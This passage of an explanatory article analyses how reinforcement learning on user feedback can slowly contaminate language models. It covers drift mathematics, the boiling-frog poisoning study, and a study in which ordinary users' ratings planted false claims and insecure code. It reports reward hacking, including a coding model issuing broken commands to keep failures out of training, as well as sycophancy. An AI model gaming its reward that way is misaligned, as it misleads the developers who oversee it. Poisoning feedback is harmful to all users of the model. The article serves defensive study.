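# Slow contamination of AI models through reinforcement learning on user feedback: mechanisms and detection

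## How use of a deployed model becomes training data

Reinforcement learning on user feedback trains an AI model with the reactions of the people who use it. A company releases a language model (a program that writes text or code in reply to a request), records what users do with the replies, turns those reactions into a numerical score, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of replies more likely. It then releases the adjusted model and collects new reactions for the next round of training, forming a feedback loop. Meta, OpenAI and the maker of the programming tool Cursor have described loops of this kind in their own products.

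User reactions are an imperfect record of what the developer wants. Contamination is a lasting, unwanted shift in a model, or in the signal that trains it, caused by feedback that does not reflect the developer's aim. It can be accidental or deliberate, and deliberate contamination is called poisoning. Slow contamination builds up over many updates, none of which looks alarming by itself.

### One reaction's path round the loop

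*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how Meta turned use of its Meta AI chatbot into training data. Users can press and hold on an answer and pick a heart emoji, but only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team gathered a million answers, each with the conversation before it, and labelled them 1 (heart) or 0 (no heart). They over-sampled the answers with hearts until these made up a tenth of the set. They then trained a second language model on this set to estimate the probability that a given answer will get a heart.

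That second model, called a reward model, scores responses without further input from users. It can score answers that no user has ever seen, and any wrong lesson it learned from the hearts affects every score.

The team then updated the chatbot model, which in this role is called the policy (a rule that gives each possible response a probability). The model wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, and training shifted it towards the one with the best score. Hearts were only part of the reward, with a weight of 0.1 in a moderate version of the experiment and 0.3 in an aggressive one. Two other reward models, which the team had trained on annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version ended as a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

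Meta then tested the checkpoints in an A/B test, in which real users were assigned a version at random. Over at least a million prompts per version, the moderate model drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive one 28% more, while their helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%, respectively. In absolute terms, the gains are small, since at one heart per thousand messages, 9.7% amounts to 97 extra hearts per million messages. If a company likes such a result, it releases the new version to everyone, and later answers then come from a model already shaped by earlier hearts.

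### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a written complaint or a choice between two answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the company's training signals. The people who leave such ratings are self-selected, and the design of the feedback tools makes the selection worse. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026) reports a study with eBay that reviewed the industry's current feedback tools. It repeatedly found that the tools were hard to discover and unclearly worded, and that their designers had given little thought to what users gain by answering.

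Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from a user's behaviour. It is far more plentiful than explicit feedback because every user produces it, but the developer has to guess what the behaviour means. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict whether users of Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger would continue a conversation within ten minutes. OpenClaw-RL, a research system from Princeton that keeps training while it serves users, treats a repeated question as a sign of dissatisfaction, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. It also learns from corrections. A user who writes that the model should have checked a file first is specifying what it should do differently, which a thumbs-down does not do.

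The line between implicit and explicit feedback is not always clear. Han and colleagues classify heart reactions as implicit, though users give them deliberately, by pressing and holding a message and choosing the emoji.

It is hard to tell what users think of a model's output when they don't respond to it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of a training loop for code completion, in which the editor suggests the next piece of code and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. If ten seconds pass without a Tab, or the programmer edits something else, the software records a rejection, even if the suggestion was good and the programmer was still reading it after eleven seconds.

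*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses the general problem as a formula. The recorded event depends on the user's true preference, which nobody observes, and separately on whether the user takes an action that leaves a trace, such as copying the response. Suppose 80% of readers like a piece of advice and 5% of those copy it, while 50% like a snippet of code and half of those copy it. Then 4% of readers copy the advice and 25% copy the code. A reward that counts copies will rank the code far above the advice, even though more people liked the advice, and collecting more data will not fix this.

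Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy in practice. They tried five but ended up relying on two, continued conversation and thumbs-up, and used these only to help choose training examples. Rankings by trained annotators remained their main source of reward.

### From judgements to reward, and from reward to a new model

These loops derive from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw text predictors into chat assistants. In RLHF, paid annotators usually judge the responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the core of the method as a repeated cycle in which the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights slightly toward higher scores.

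The reward model itself comes from preference data, that is, records of which responses people favoured. Annotators see two responses, A and B, to the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley-Terry rule links those picks to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the rule assigns high probability to the choices people made. The rule does not account for the reason behind a choice, so a hasty or bad-faith comparison affects the scores as much as a careful one.

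A policy that chases the score and nothing else will soon produce odd text, because the reward model is only reliable near the kind of responses it saw in training. Developers therefore usually subtract a charge for moving away from a reference model. The policy then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the probability the policy gives a response divided by the probability the reference gives it. It is zero if the two models agree everywhere. A response that the policy has made ten times as likely counts as log 10, or about 2.3, in the average. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by β, which sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference.

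How much protection the penalty gives depends on the reference model. Han and colleagues used the penalty to hold the policy near the base model they had started from. Nie and colleagues used a running average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints as their reference. Because this average moves with the policy, though more slowly, it penalizes the policy less for drift that has already happened. RLinf used no penalty and relied on small steps to keep the model stable. Its experiment also used a language model in place of real users, so it tested the training system but not the quality of people's reactions.

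Two newer methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the same pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry rule, but replaces the score with the policy's change in log-probability multiplied by β. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single responses marked good or bad, not pairs. This suits thumbs data, since a user normally sees and rates one answer. The lack of a reward model matters for contamination because engineers can examine a reward model before training anything on it, whereas DPO and KTO train the policy directly on any bad judgements in the data.

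Cursor used feedback even more directly to train Tab, its code-completion model, by making the user's action the reward. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain this with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is at least 25% and showing nothing otherwise. The model they trained with a more elaborate version of this reward made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

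### How fast the loops turn

Tab's method also explains why some companies want their feedback loops to run quickly. The update is correct only for actions sampled from the policy being trained. Once the weights have changed, earlier acceptances and rejections are responses to the previous version of the model, and the most direct way to get fresh data is to release the new checkpoint and record how users respond.

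*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out coding tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns them into reward signals and computes new weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through automated test suites, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

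In A/B testing on Composer 1.5, the model's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report sample sizes, error margins or the reward formula. Without the formula, outsiders cannot tell how much the test metrics overlap with what training rewarded. If the overlap is large, the results show that the optimization worked, but not necessarily that users were better off.

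Other loops are far slower. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in roughly its first year. Each update combined many separately tested adjustments.

| Loop | Time per update | Checks before full release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | None described | Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain |
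| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours | Automated test suites | Jackson and colleagues |
| Meta's character chatbots | About 5 weeks | Offline tests, safety review, seven-day A/B test | Nie and colleagues |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About 10 weeks | Offline tests, hands-on expert trials, safety tests, small A/B test | OpenAI |

The figure for Meta is based on eight public versions between August 2024 and April 2025, but one passage of the paper dates the end of the series to September 2025, which would make the interval longer.

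A week-long A/B test spans 33 five-hour cycles, so it can measure the combined effect of a run of updates but can't check each one. Only the automated tests can check individual checkpoints. Meta's experience suggests what a loop can miss without a live test of each update. When Nie and colleagues compared their twelfth version with earlier work, their reward model scored the new version's answers higher 70.7% of the time on user traffic, more than for any successful version. On internal traffic the figure was 43.7%, and in the live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The policy had learned to exploit the reward model. Afterwards the team treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

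There is still a reasonable case for the fast loop. Fresh data make each update more accurate, and Jackson and colleagues argue that real users with work to finish are harder to exploit than a simulated benchmark, so attempts to game the reward soon show up as problems to fix. They note that this holds only if the reward captures what users want.

User data can also enter training more slowly. In July 2026 Cursor announced Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of developers working with coding agents. Cursor describes reinforcement learning on difficult problems in realistic environments and does not mention a live loop with users. For the later Grok 4.7, it reports a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Such data take a whole model generation to get from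 use to release, so a distortion in them would take longer to reach users and longer to trace back to its source.

### Where contamination comes from

Some people deliberately manipulate feedback, perhaps to make a model favour a product or repeat a falsehood. Each person has a small influence on training, but that influence is larger where honest feedback is rare. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a person who hearts 100 answers supplies as many hearts as ordinary users leave on 100,000. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial. They kept adversarial examples in the training data for their heart model because a light filter had barely helped, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them.

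Far more feedback comes from users who mean no harm but whose approval is a poor guide to response quality. People seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one, so the heart model sometimes gave lower scores to responses that Meta wanted. It was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, because hearts do not show whether an answer is true. Sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, has the same cause. It led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

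The policy can also exploit the signal through reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without serving its purpose. This requires no intent, only a pattern that happens to be rewarded. Meta's users tended to leave hearts at the end of a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the aggressive version of the experiment, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished talking. Composer learned other exploits, including broken commands that kept likely failures out of the training data.

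The goodbyes show how these sources overlap. A harmless habit among users created the pattern, and optimization then amplified it. If someone had planted the hearts on purpose, training would have used them in the same way.

Contamination is slow in the sense that each update changes the model too little for the checks to catch. A release test normally checks whether the new checkpoint is noticeably worse than the one it replaces, and it tolerates small losses because scores vary from run to run. A model can therefore pass every test and still change in ways its developers would have rejected had they seen the whole change at once. The number of updates matters more than the time elapsed. GPT-4o went through five major updates in about a year, while a loop that updates a model every five hours could make 144 in thirty days.

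## How small shifts add up over many updates

A shift too small for a release test to catch does little harm by itself. Small shifts add up to a large one when they are in the same direction, later training does not undo them, and each new version of the model helps produce the next round of training data.

Suppose each of twelve updates moves some measure of a model's behaviour by 0.3. If all the moves go the same way, the total is 3.6. If each goes up or down at random, the total is typically only about 1 in either direction, because random moves partly cancel and their typical total grows with the square root of their number. Careless clicks and unlucky samples cause random moves, but a habit that many users share, such as reacting to goodbyes with a heart, pushes in a consistent direction, as does a campaign to make the model favour one product.

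Later training undoes a shift only if its data contains evidence against that shift. The heart reactions Meta used as feedback were a poor guide to truth, so more of them would not have corrected a model that had begun to give false answers.

These loops are designed so that the model helps produce its own training data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard online form of RLHF in which, each round, the developer samples two answers to a new prompt from the current policy, adds the comparison between them to a growing dataset, and retrains on the whole dataset. How much feedback a behaviour gets therefore depends on how often the policy produces it, and a behaviour it never produces gets none. Developers have good reason to keep sampling from the current policy because, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, a reward model trained on the first policy's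 outputs learns from mostly low-scoring responses, and its scores can stop matching human preferences once later policies produce better ones.

### A twelve-week example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a measurement. A model recommends a product that nobody asked about in 1% of its responses. The odds of this behaviour are p/(1 − p), or 1 to 99, and the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is −4.60. Each weekly update adds 0.3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.35. After n weeks the share of bad responses is

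p = sigmoid(−4.60 + 0.3n)

| Week | Log-odds | Share of responses | Rise in the latest week (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1.0% | – |
| 1 | −4.30 | 1.3% | 0.3 |
| 4 | −3.40 | 3.2% | 0.8 |
| 8 | −2.20 | 10% | 2.4 |
| 12 | −1.00 | 27% | 5.5 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 55% | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 80% | 5.2 |

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the first update would raise the expected number of bad responses from 10 to about 13, a difference that chance alone easily produces. The twelfth update adds sixteen times as many percentage points as the first, although it changes the log-odds by the same amount. Someone who looked only at the percentage of bad responses might search for a new cause around week 10, even though there is none.

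How early a statistical test can detect such a curve depends on the background noise. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found that, in simulated robots with slowly drifting sensor data, the noise in each environment determined whether good detection was possible, not the type of detector.

Meta's heart experiment gives a rough idea of whether a step of 0.3 is plausible. In the aggressive version, a single training run raised the log-odds of a goodbye by 1.4, which equals between four and five of the weekly steps in the example. A more cautious update would probably move the model less.

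### Why a rare behaviour starts slowly

The example assumes a constant step in log-odds. A plain policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, takes steps whose size depends on how common the behaviour already is. Let θ be the log-odds of the behaviour, and suppose that the behaviour earns a reward of A while every other response earns 0. The expected reward is then A × p, and its slope with respect to θ is

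d(A × p)/dθ = A × p(1 − p)

Each update moves θ by this slope times a learning rate. The slope includes the factor p because the policy receives the reward only when it produces the behaviour. At a rate of 1%, only one in a hundred rollouts (the responses generated during training) contains it. The factor 1 − p shrinks the step again once nearly every response shows the behaviour, because there is little left to change.

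Each update moves the log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's share. This product is 0.0099 at a share of 1%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%, so the log-odds move about 25 times as fast at 50% as at 1%. If the learning rate makes the largest possible step 0.3, the behaviour needs about 43 weekly updates to go from 1% to 2%, about 80 in total to reach 10%, and only another 12 to reach 50%. A team that tracked it for most of a year would see it rise by a single percentage point and could reasonably think it harmless.

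Common training methods can shorten the slow phase. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is 1 or 0, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a rewarded response. With large groups, the log-odds then move in proportion to that square root, which is only five times as fast at 50% as at 1%. The division helps a model learn rare correct solutions to hard problems, but it also amplifies a rare bad behaviour if the reward favours it.

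### Fixed and moving reference models

The KL penalty might seem to rule out large drift, but it can do so only if the reference model stays the same.

In the policy that maximises expected reward minus β × KL, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward. If the bad behaviour earns Δr more than the alternatives, training all the way to this optimum adds Δr/β to its log-odds. A reward advantage of 0.03 with β = 0.1 gives the step of 0.3 in the example.

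If the reference is always the original model, a second round of training with the same reward has the same optimum as the first, so the behaviour rises to 1.3% in week 1 and stays there, however many updates follow. If the developer keeps the same β but makes the latest checkpoint the new reference after every update, each round adds another 0.3 to the log-odds, and the behaviour reaches 27% in week 12.

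*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that training with a reset reference in the i-th round has the same optimum as training with the original reference and a penalty of β/i, provided that every earlier round reached its optimum. With weekly resets, the effective penalty protecting against a steady bias is therefore one-twelfth of its original strength by week 12.

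Developers still have a reason to reset, because the same study found that resets performed better than using a weaker penalty from the start. It attributes this to the penalty, which after a reset keeps the policy close to the region where the reward model worked well in the previous round. This helps if the reward model was right about that region, but the penalty holds the policy there just as firmly if contaminated feedback made the region look good.

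The distances themselves are easy to misread. The unit of KL divergence is the nat when the logarithms are natural ones. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance that the policy has moved:

KL ≈ ½ × F × d²

Here d is the distance and F measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to movement in that direction. Twelve equal steps in one direction cover twelve times the distance of a single step, so they produce about 144 times the KL. If each new checkpoint is 0.01 nats from the one before, the last is about 1.44 nats from the start. If the steps went in unrelated directions, the total would be about 0.12 nats. A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one measures 0.01 nats every time.

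The figure of 1.44 is only a rough estimate, because the calculation assumes that F stays constant, which becomes doubtful as the total grows. In the twelve-week example, F rises because it is proportional to p(1 − p). The largest weekly KL is 0.008 nats and the twelve weekly values sum to 0.04, yet the final policy is 0.67 nats from the original. That is about sixteen times the sum, whereas the square rule would give twelve times.

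Real training runs seem to fit the square rule fairly well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, as expected under the rule if reward grows linearly with distance. The team concluded that most of the training stayed in the range of small changes.

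A reference that follows the policy slowly, like the running average that Nie and colleagues used, falls between the two cases. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reference's log-odds move a tenth of the way towards the new policy's after each update. The behaviour's log-odds then rise by 0.3 in the first round and by 0.03 in each later one, so it reaches 27% after 111 updates instead of 12. This takes more than two years at one update a week, but only 23 days at one every five hours.

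The limit that a fixed reference places on the shift depends on the reward. If the share of contaminated feedback grows enough to double the reward advantage, the permitted shift in log-odds doubles too. The goodbyes spread even though Han and colleagues used a fixed reference. The penalty also restrains improvements the developer wants, so a team that updates its model for months will eventually be tempted to move the reference.

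### The boiling-frog experiment

The classic measurement of gradual contamination comes from network security. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that monitors traffic on a backbone network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with data. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal traffic, and it raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them.

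Normal traffic changes over time, so the researchers assumed that the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything the current detector flagged. An attacker who controls an entry point to the network sends junk traffic along the route of the planned attack. Some of it gets past the detector and into the training data, so the next detector treats more variation on that route as normal. The researchers called the gradual version of this attack "boiling frog", after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water.

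The experiment tested weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. Before the poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of denial-of-service attacks. After three weeks, it missed 50% at the 5% growth rate and more than 70% at the 15% rate. Slower growth also worked but took longer. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that in the same experiment, the miss rate at 2% growth had passed 50% by the tenth week.

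The weekly filtering hardly helped. At the three slower rates, it consistently removed about 5% of the junk. At the 15% rate, it removed more at first, but after a month it was also removing only about 5%, because by then the detector had learned from junk that earlier versions had missed.

Rubinstein and colleagues retrained the detector from scratch each week, so no parameters carried over from one version to the next. Contamination still carried over through the data, because each week's detector selected the training data for the next. The same can happen with a language model if the current model, or a reward model trained alongside it, helps filter the next training set.

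The results have two limitations. The multi-week experiment used simulated traffic with a stable weekly pattern, because six months of records from the Abilene research network varied so much that the detector often performed poorly even without an attack. The researchers argued that stable traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so a failure there is strong evidence of weakness. Their estimate of how much the attacker gains by going slowly is less convincing. They compared weekly increases of 5% for three weeks with the 18% increase an attacker would need to reach the same 50% in a single week. But three increases of 5% compound to about 16%, and the 18% figure comes from the Abilene data, not the simulation. The attacker gained mainly by making each step small, since the total increase was only slightly smaller.

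The team also built a more robust detector that measures variation with medians, so a few extreme values have little effect on what it learns. According to Nelson, it missed fewer than 20% of attacks after ten weeks of growth at 1% or 2%. At 5% and 15%, the share of missed attacks peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because the detector rejected more and more of the growing junk. The slowest attacks still made some progress.

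### Theory of attacks on models that keep learning

Nelson also describes a simple geometric model of how much work an attacker must do. A detector treats every data point within a fixed radius of the average of its past data as normal. The attacker keeps adding points just inside the edge, all on one side, and the average moves towards them. If the detector started with N honest points and never discards anything, moving its centre by D radii takes at least

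N × (e^D − 1)

attack points. With 1,000 honest points, a shift of one radius takes about 1,700 attack points and a shift of three radii about 19,000. The attacker's cost rises exponentially because every point already in the data, including the attacker's own earlier ones, holds the average in place.

The same property makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes in the data. Nelson calls this model's retraining rule unrealistic and cites later work by Kloft and Laskov on more practical ones. The choice of rule greatly affects how many points an attacker needs. If the detector keeps only the most recent N points, each new point displaces an old one, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to how far the attacker wants to move the detector.

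Feedback loops for language models also differ in whether they keep old data. The online procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* keeps every comparison, so if each round adds the same number, the twelfth round contributes only a twelfth of the dataset. Cursor trains each new version of Composer on interactions with the current checkpoint, so older honest data does not limit the influence of new data in this way. However, keeping every comparison also keeps the contaminated ones. If twelve clean rounds follow twelve contaminated ones, half of the dataset still comes from the contaminated period.

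Researchers have also studied, in theory, how well an attacker can do against a model that learns from a stream of data. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, treated the choice of poisoned examples as an optimization problem for an attacker who can alter a small fraction of the stream. In practice, an attacker does not know what other users will contribute later. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, modelled that situation as a control problem, in which the attacker adjusts each move to the current state of the model. Their attacks came close to the optimum in experiments, so the unpredictability of honest users may not be much of a defence.

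The evidence on defences is mixed. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) derives conditions under which four standard defences stop rapid poisoning or allow it. Against a weaker and more realistic attacker, the outcome depended on how easy the learning problem was. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reports a more optimistic result for neural networks that detect attacks on industrial control systems. These detectors also kept learning from new data but resisted gradual poisoning. Larger shifts set off alarms, either on the poisoned data or on a clean sample kept for checking.

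A clean sample works well if everyone agrees on what a normal reading looks like. Assembling one for a chatbot is harder because a developer would have to specify in advance how warm, brief or deferential a good answer should be. The theory therefore supports the general claim that gradual poisoning can work, but it does not establish how fast a deployed language model would drift.

### What works against accumulation

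Growth slows once a behaviour is common, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p rises above 50%. In the twelve-week example, the weekly rise peaks at about 7.5 percentage points around week 16. The slowdown comes too late to prevent much of the harm, since more than half of all responses are bad by then.

A fixed reference model can make growth level off much earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analysed GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and a fixed reference model. The probability of the rewarded outcome in each round follows from its probability in the previous round and in the reference model. If this probability converges, it does so to a fixed point that depends on the reference model. Users may also tire of a behaviour they see all the time and reward it less, but developers can't count on that with flattery or unobtrusive product recommendations.

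Fresh, unbiased feedback counteracts the drift. Suppose that each week's honest judgements remove a fifth of the accumulated excess in log-odds, and the contaminated feedback then adds its usual 0.3. The excess approaches 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and the bad behaviour levels off at about 4.3% of responses. Without the correction, it would reach 27% in week 12 and keep rising. The honest feedback has to continue and has to penalise this particular behaviour, but it does not have to outweigh the contamination every week.

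More feedback from the same users will not correct the drift if their shared habit caused it. Correction also starts as slowly as the contamination did. When a behaviour appears in 1% of responses, annotators who judge 1,000 random responses see about ten examples of it, and under a plain policy gradient the downward push contains the same small factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the behaviour. *RLHF Deciphered* describes repeated rounds of labelling and retraining as effective but expensive and time-consuming, and avoiding that expense is much of the appeal of user feedback.

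Retraining from a clean start removes the drift that has built up in the old policy's parameters, so it does not pass directly into the new policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts each policy from the same supervised model, which has learned from labelled examples but has not yet been through reinforcement learning. The pipeline also applies a KL penalty when the policy moves away from that starting point.

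A restart works only if the training data and the reward model are clean too. The detector in the boiling-frog experiment also started afresh every week and still went wrong. If the data or the reward model is contaminated, the new policy relearns the old behaviour from stored comparisons or from text that earlier versions of the model wrote. A restart also discards every improvement that honest users contributed, unless the developer can separate the good feedback from the bad and retrain on the good feedback. Restarting every five hours would defeat the purpose of a fast loop, so a team that runs one would more plausibly restart less often. The longer the interval, the further a steady bias can move the model before the next restart.

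## Poisoning by people with ordinary user accounts

A rare behaviour is hard to reinforce because the model has to produce it before anyone can reward it. But users can put almost anything in a prompt, including a false claim for the model to repeat, so a user who wants to change the model can make a response common in their own conversations even if it hardly ever occurs in other people's. The user then rates the responses, and the ratings enter the next round of training along with everyone else's.

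In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Andreas and colleagues tested whether such ratings can change a model for all its users. The team, from MIT and IBM Research, later added open-ended questions and a second training method to the study.

### What an ordinary account allows

The attacker in this study can write prompts and give responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, like any other user. The attacker has no access to the model's weights, the training data or other people's conversations, and the model writes all the responses. Much of the earlier research on poisoning assumed a more powerful attacker, such as one who could write whole preference records.

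Averaging ratings across users limits one person's influence only on topics that many users rate. If one person supplies every rating on an obscure subject, no other ratings offset theirs. Hilel and colleagues list several reasons why people have considered user feedback safe to train on, including that so many users contribute that no single person's ratings are expected to count for much.

Another reason is that users cannot dictate responses, although a prompt can make a particular response very likely. Researchers had also described preference training as shallow, meaning that it changes a model's tone, style and refusals but not its factual knowledge. To check this, the team first gave the attacker full control over a tenth of the training records. The trained model then preferred false claims about invented animals in 97% of test questions, so preference training can do more than adjust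 style. The team still had to test how much of this effect an ordinary user could achieve.

### Why the unwanted answer should appear about half the time

Suppose the attacker wants the model to give a false answer to some target question. Hilel and colleagues argue that the attacker's prompt should meet three conditions:

- It resembles the target question, so that what the model learns from one carries over to the other.
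- It leads the model to give the false answer at least some of the time, because a user can only upvote a response that appears.
- It does not lead the model to give the false answer every time, because training would then have nothing left to increase.

The last two conditions follow from the training rule. Most of the experiments used KTO, which assigns each rated response the loss

1 − sigmoid(f × β × (r − z))

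Here f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, r is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under a fixed reference model, and z is the KL divergence between the two models for that prompt. Training lowers the loss on an upvoted response by making the response more probable, which raises r. If the model already gives that response with certainty, the probability cannot rise, so the upvote has no effect.

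Let q be the probability that the model gives the false answer to the attacker's prompt. An upvote raises the log-odds of that answer in proportion to 1 − q, and the answer appears in a share q of attempts, so the average effect per attempt is proportional to q(1 − q), which is greatest when q = 1/2. Downvoting the harmless alternative has the same average effect, because each downvote raises the log-odds of the false answer in proportion to q, and the alternative appears in a share 1 − q of attempts.

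This product also makes a rare behaviour slow to grow under a plain policy gradient. It peaks at 0.25 when q is 50%, so attempts with those odds move the model furthest. The calculation is simplified, because KTO changes the weight of each rating during training.

Hilel and colleagues therefore used prompts that made the false answer and a harmless one about equally likely. In repeated trials of 300 samples, a Qwen model gave the false answer 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B-beta, the open 7-billion-parameter model they used in their main experiments, gave it 68% of the time. At 68%, the product of the two answers' probabilities is 0.22, still close to the maximum of 0.25.

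### Results on multiple-choice questions

The standard training set had 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and stood in for ordinary users' ratings. Zephyr's developers had already trained it on UltraFeedback, so these examples alone should have changed the model little.

After one training run, the team asked the model questions without the attacker's instructions. Each question came with a false answer and a harmless one, and the team counted how often the model gave the false answer the higher probability. Some of the false claims described invented animals, such as a "wag" that lives in the African jungle, and others were fake financial headlines, including one about a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day. A third experiment tried to make the model write code that skips the check of a website's security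 certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept data.

| Target | Test | Before | After | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Multiple choice | 5% | 51% | 200 of 2,000 |
| Invented animals, with the target question added to the attacker's prompt | Multiple choice | 5% | 65% | 200 of 2,000 |
| Fake financial news | Multiple choice | 34% | 80.7% | 200 of 2,000 |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | 0–3% | 53% | 200 of 2,000 in the revised version, 2,000 of 5,000 in the first |
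| Insecure code | Open-ended | Not given | 60% | 200 of 2,000 |
| False claims | Open-ended | Not given | 16% | 5,000 of 10,000 |

The rise from 51% to 65% fits the first condition. When the attacker's prompt also contained the target question, more of what the model learned carried over to prompts containing only that question.

A model choosing at random between two answers would pick the false one half the time, so the multiple-choice percentages are less dramatic than they look. The 51% score for wags means that the model lost its strong preference for the harmless answer, not that it came to favor the false one. The 65% and 80.7% scores do show a preference for the false answer. The fake news started from a high baseline, which the team attributes to small models' tendency to make things up when asked about finance.

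General ability barely changed. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across academic subjects, stayed around 60% after training on the claims about invented animals and rose by 2% after training on the fake news. A developer who checked only these scores would see nothing wrong, because the test has no questions about the planted claims.

The team varied the amounts of ordinary and poisoned feedback to find out how much ordinary feedback it takes to dilute the poison. The first version of the study used 240 training runs for each combination, 60 for each of four fake headlines. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the share of false choices from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised it from 32% to 73%, so five times as much ordinary feedback lowered the final share by only 12 percentage points.

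The revised version reports that 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones gave 73%, but the first version's text attributes the same 73% to 1,000 poisoned examples. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, 100 is a doubtful estimate of how many an attacker needs.

Hilel and colleagues conclude from these runs that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They suggest that poisoned examples all push the model the same way, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other topics and so does not counteract them. The distinction matters in practice because one person could give 200 ratings by hand, but poisoning a tenth of a dataset like Meta's, which has a million answers, would take 100,000.

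The suggested explanation also points to a gap in the experiment. The ordinary examples, from UltraFeedback, had nothing to do with the fake headlines, so they could not counteract them. Users of a real chatbot often ask about the stock market or the Federal Reserve, and some would counteract the poisoning by downvoting false answers. Such downvotes would be much rarer for an obscure topic, so an attacker would probably have more success there.

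### Open-ended answers and DPO

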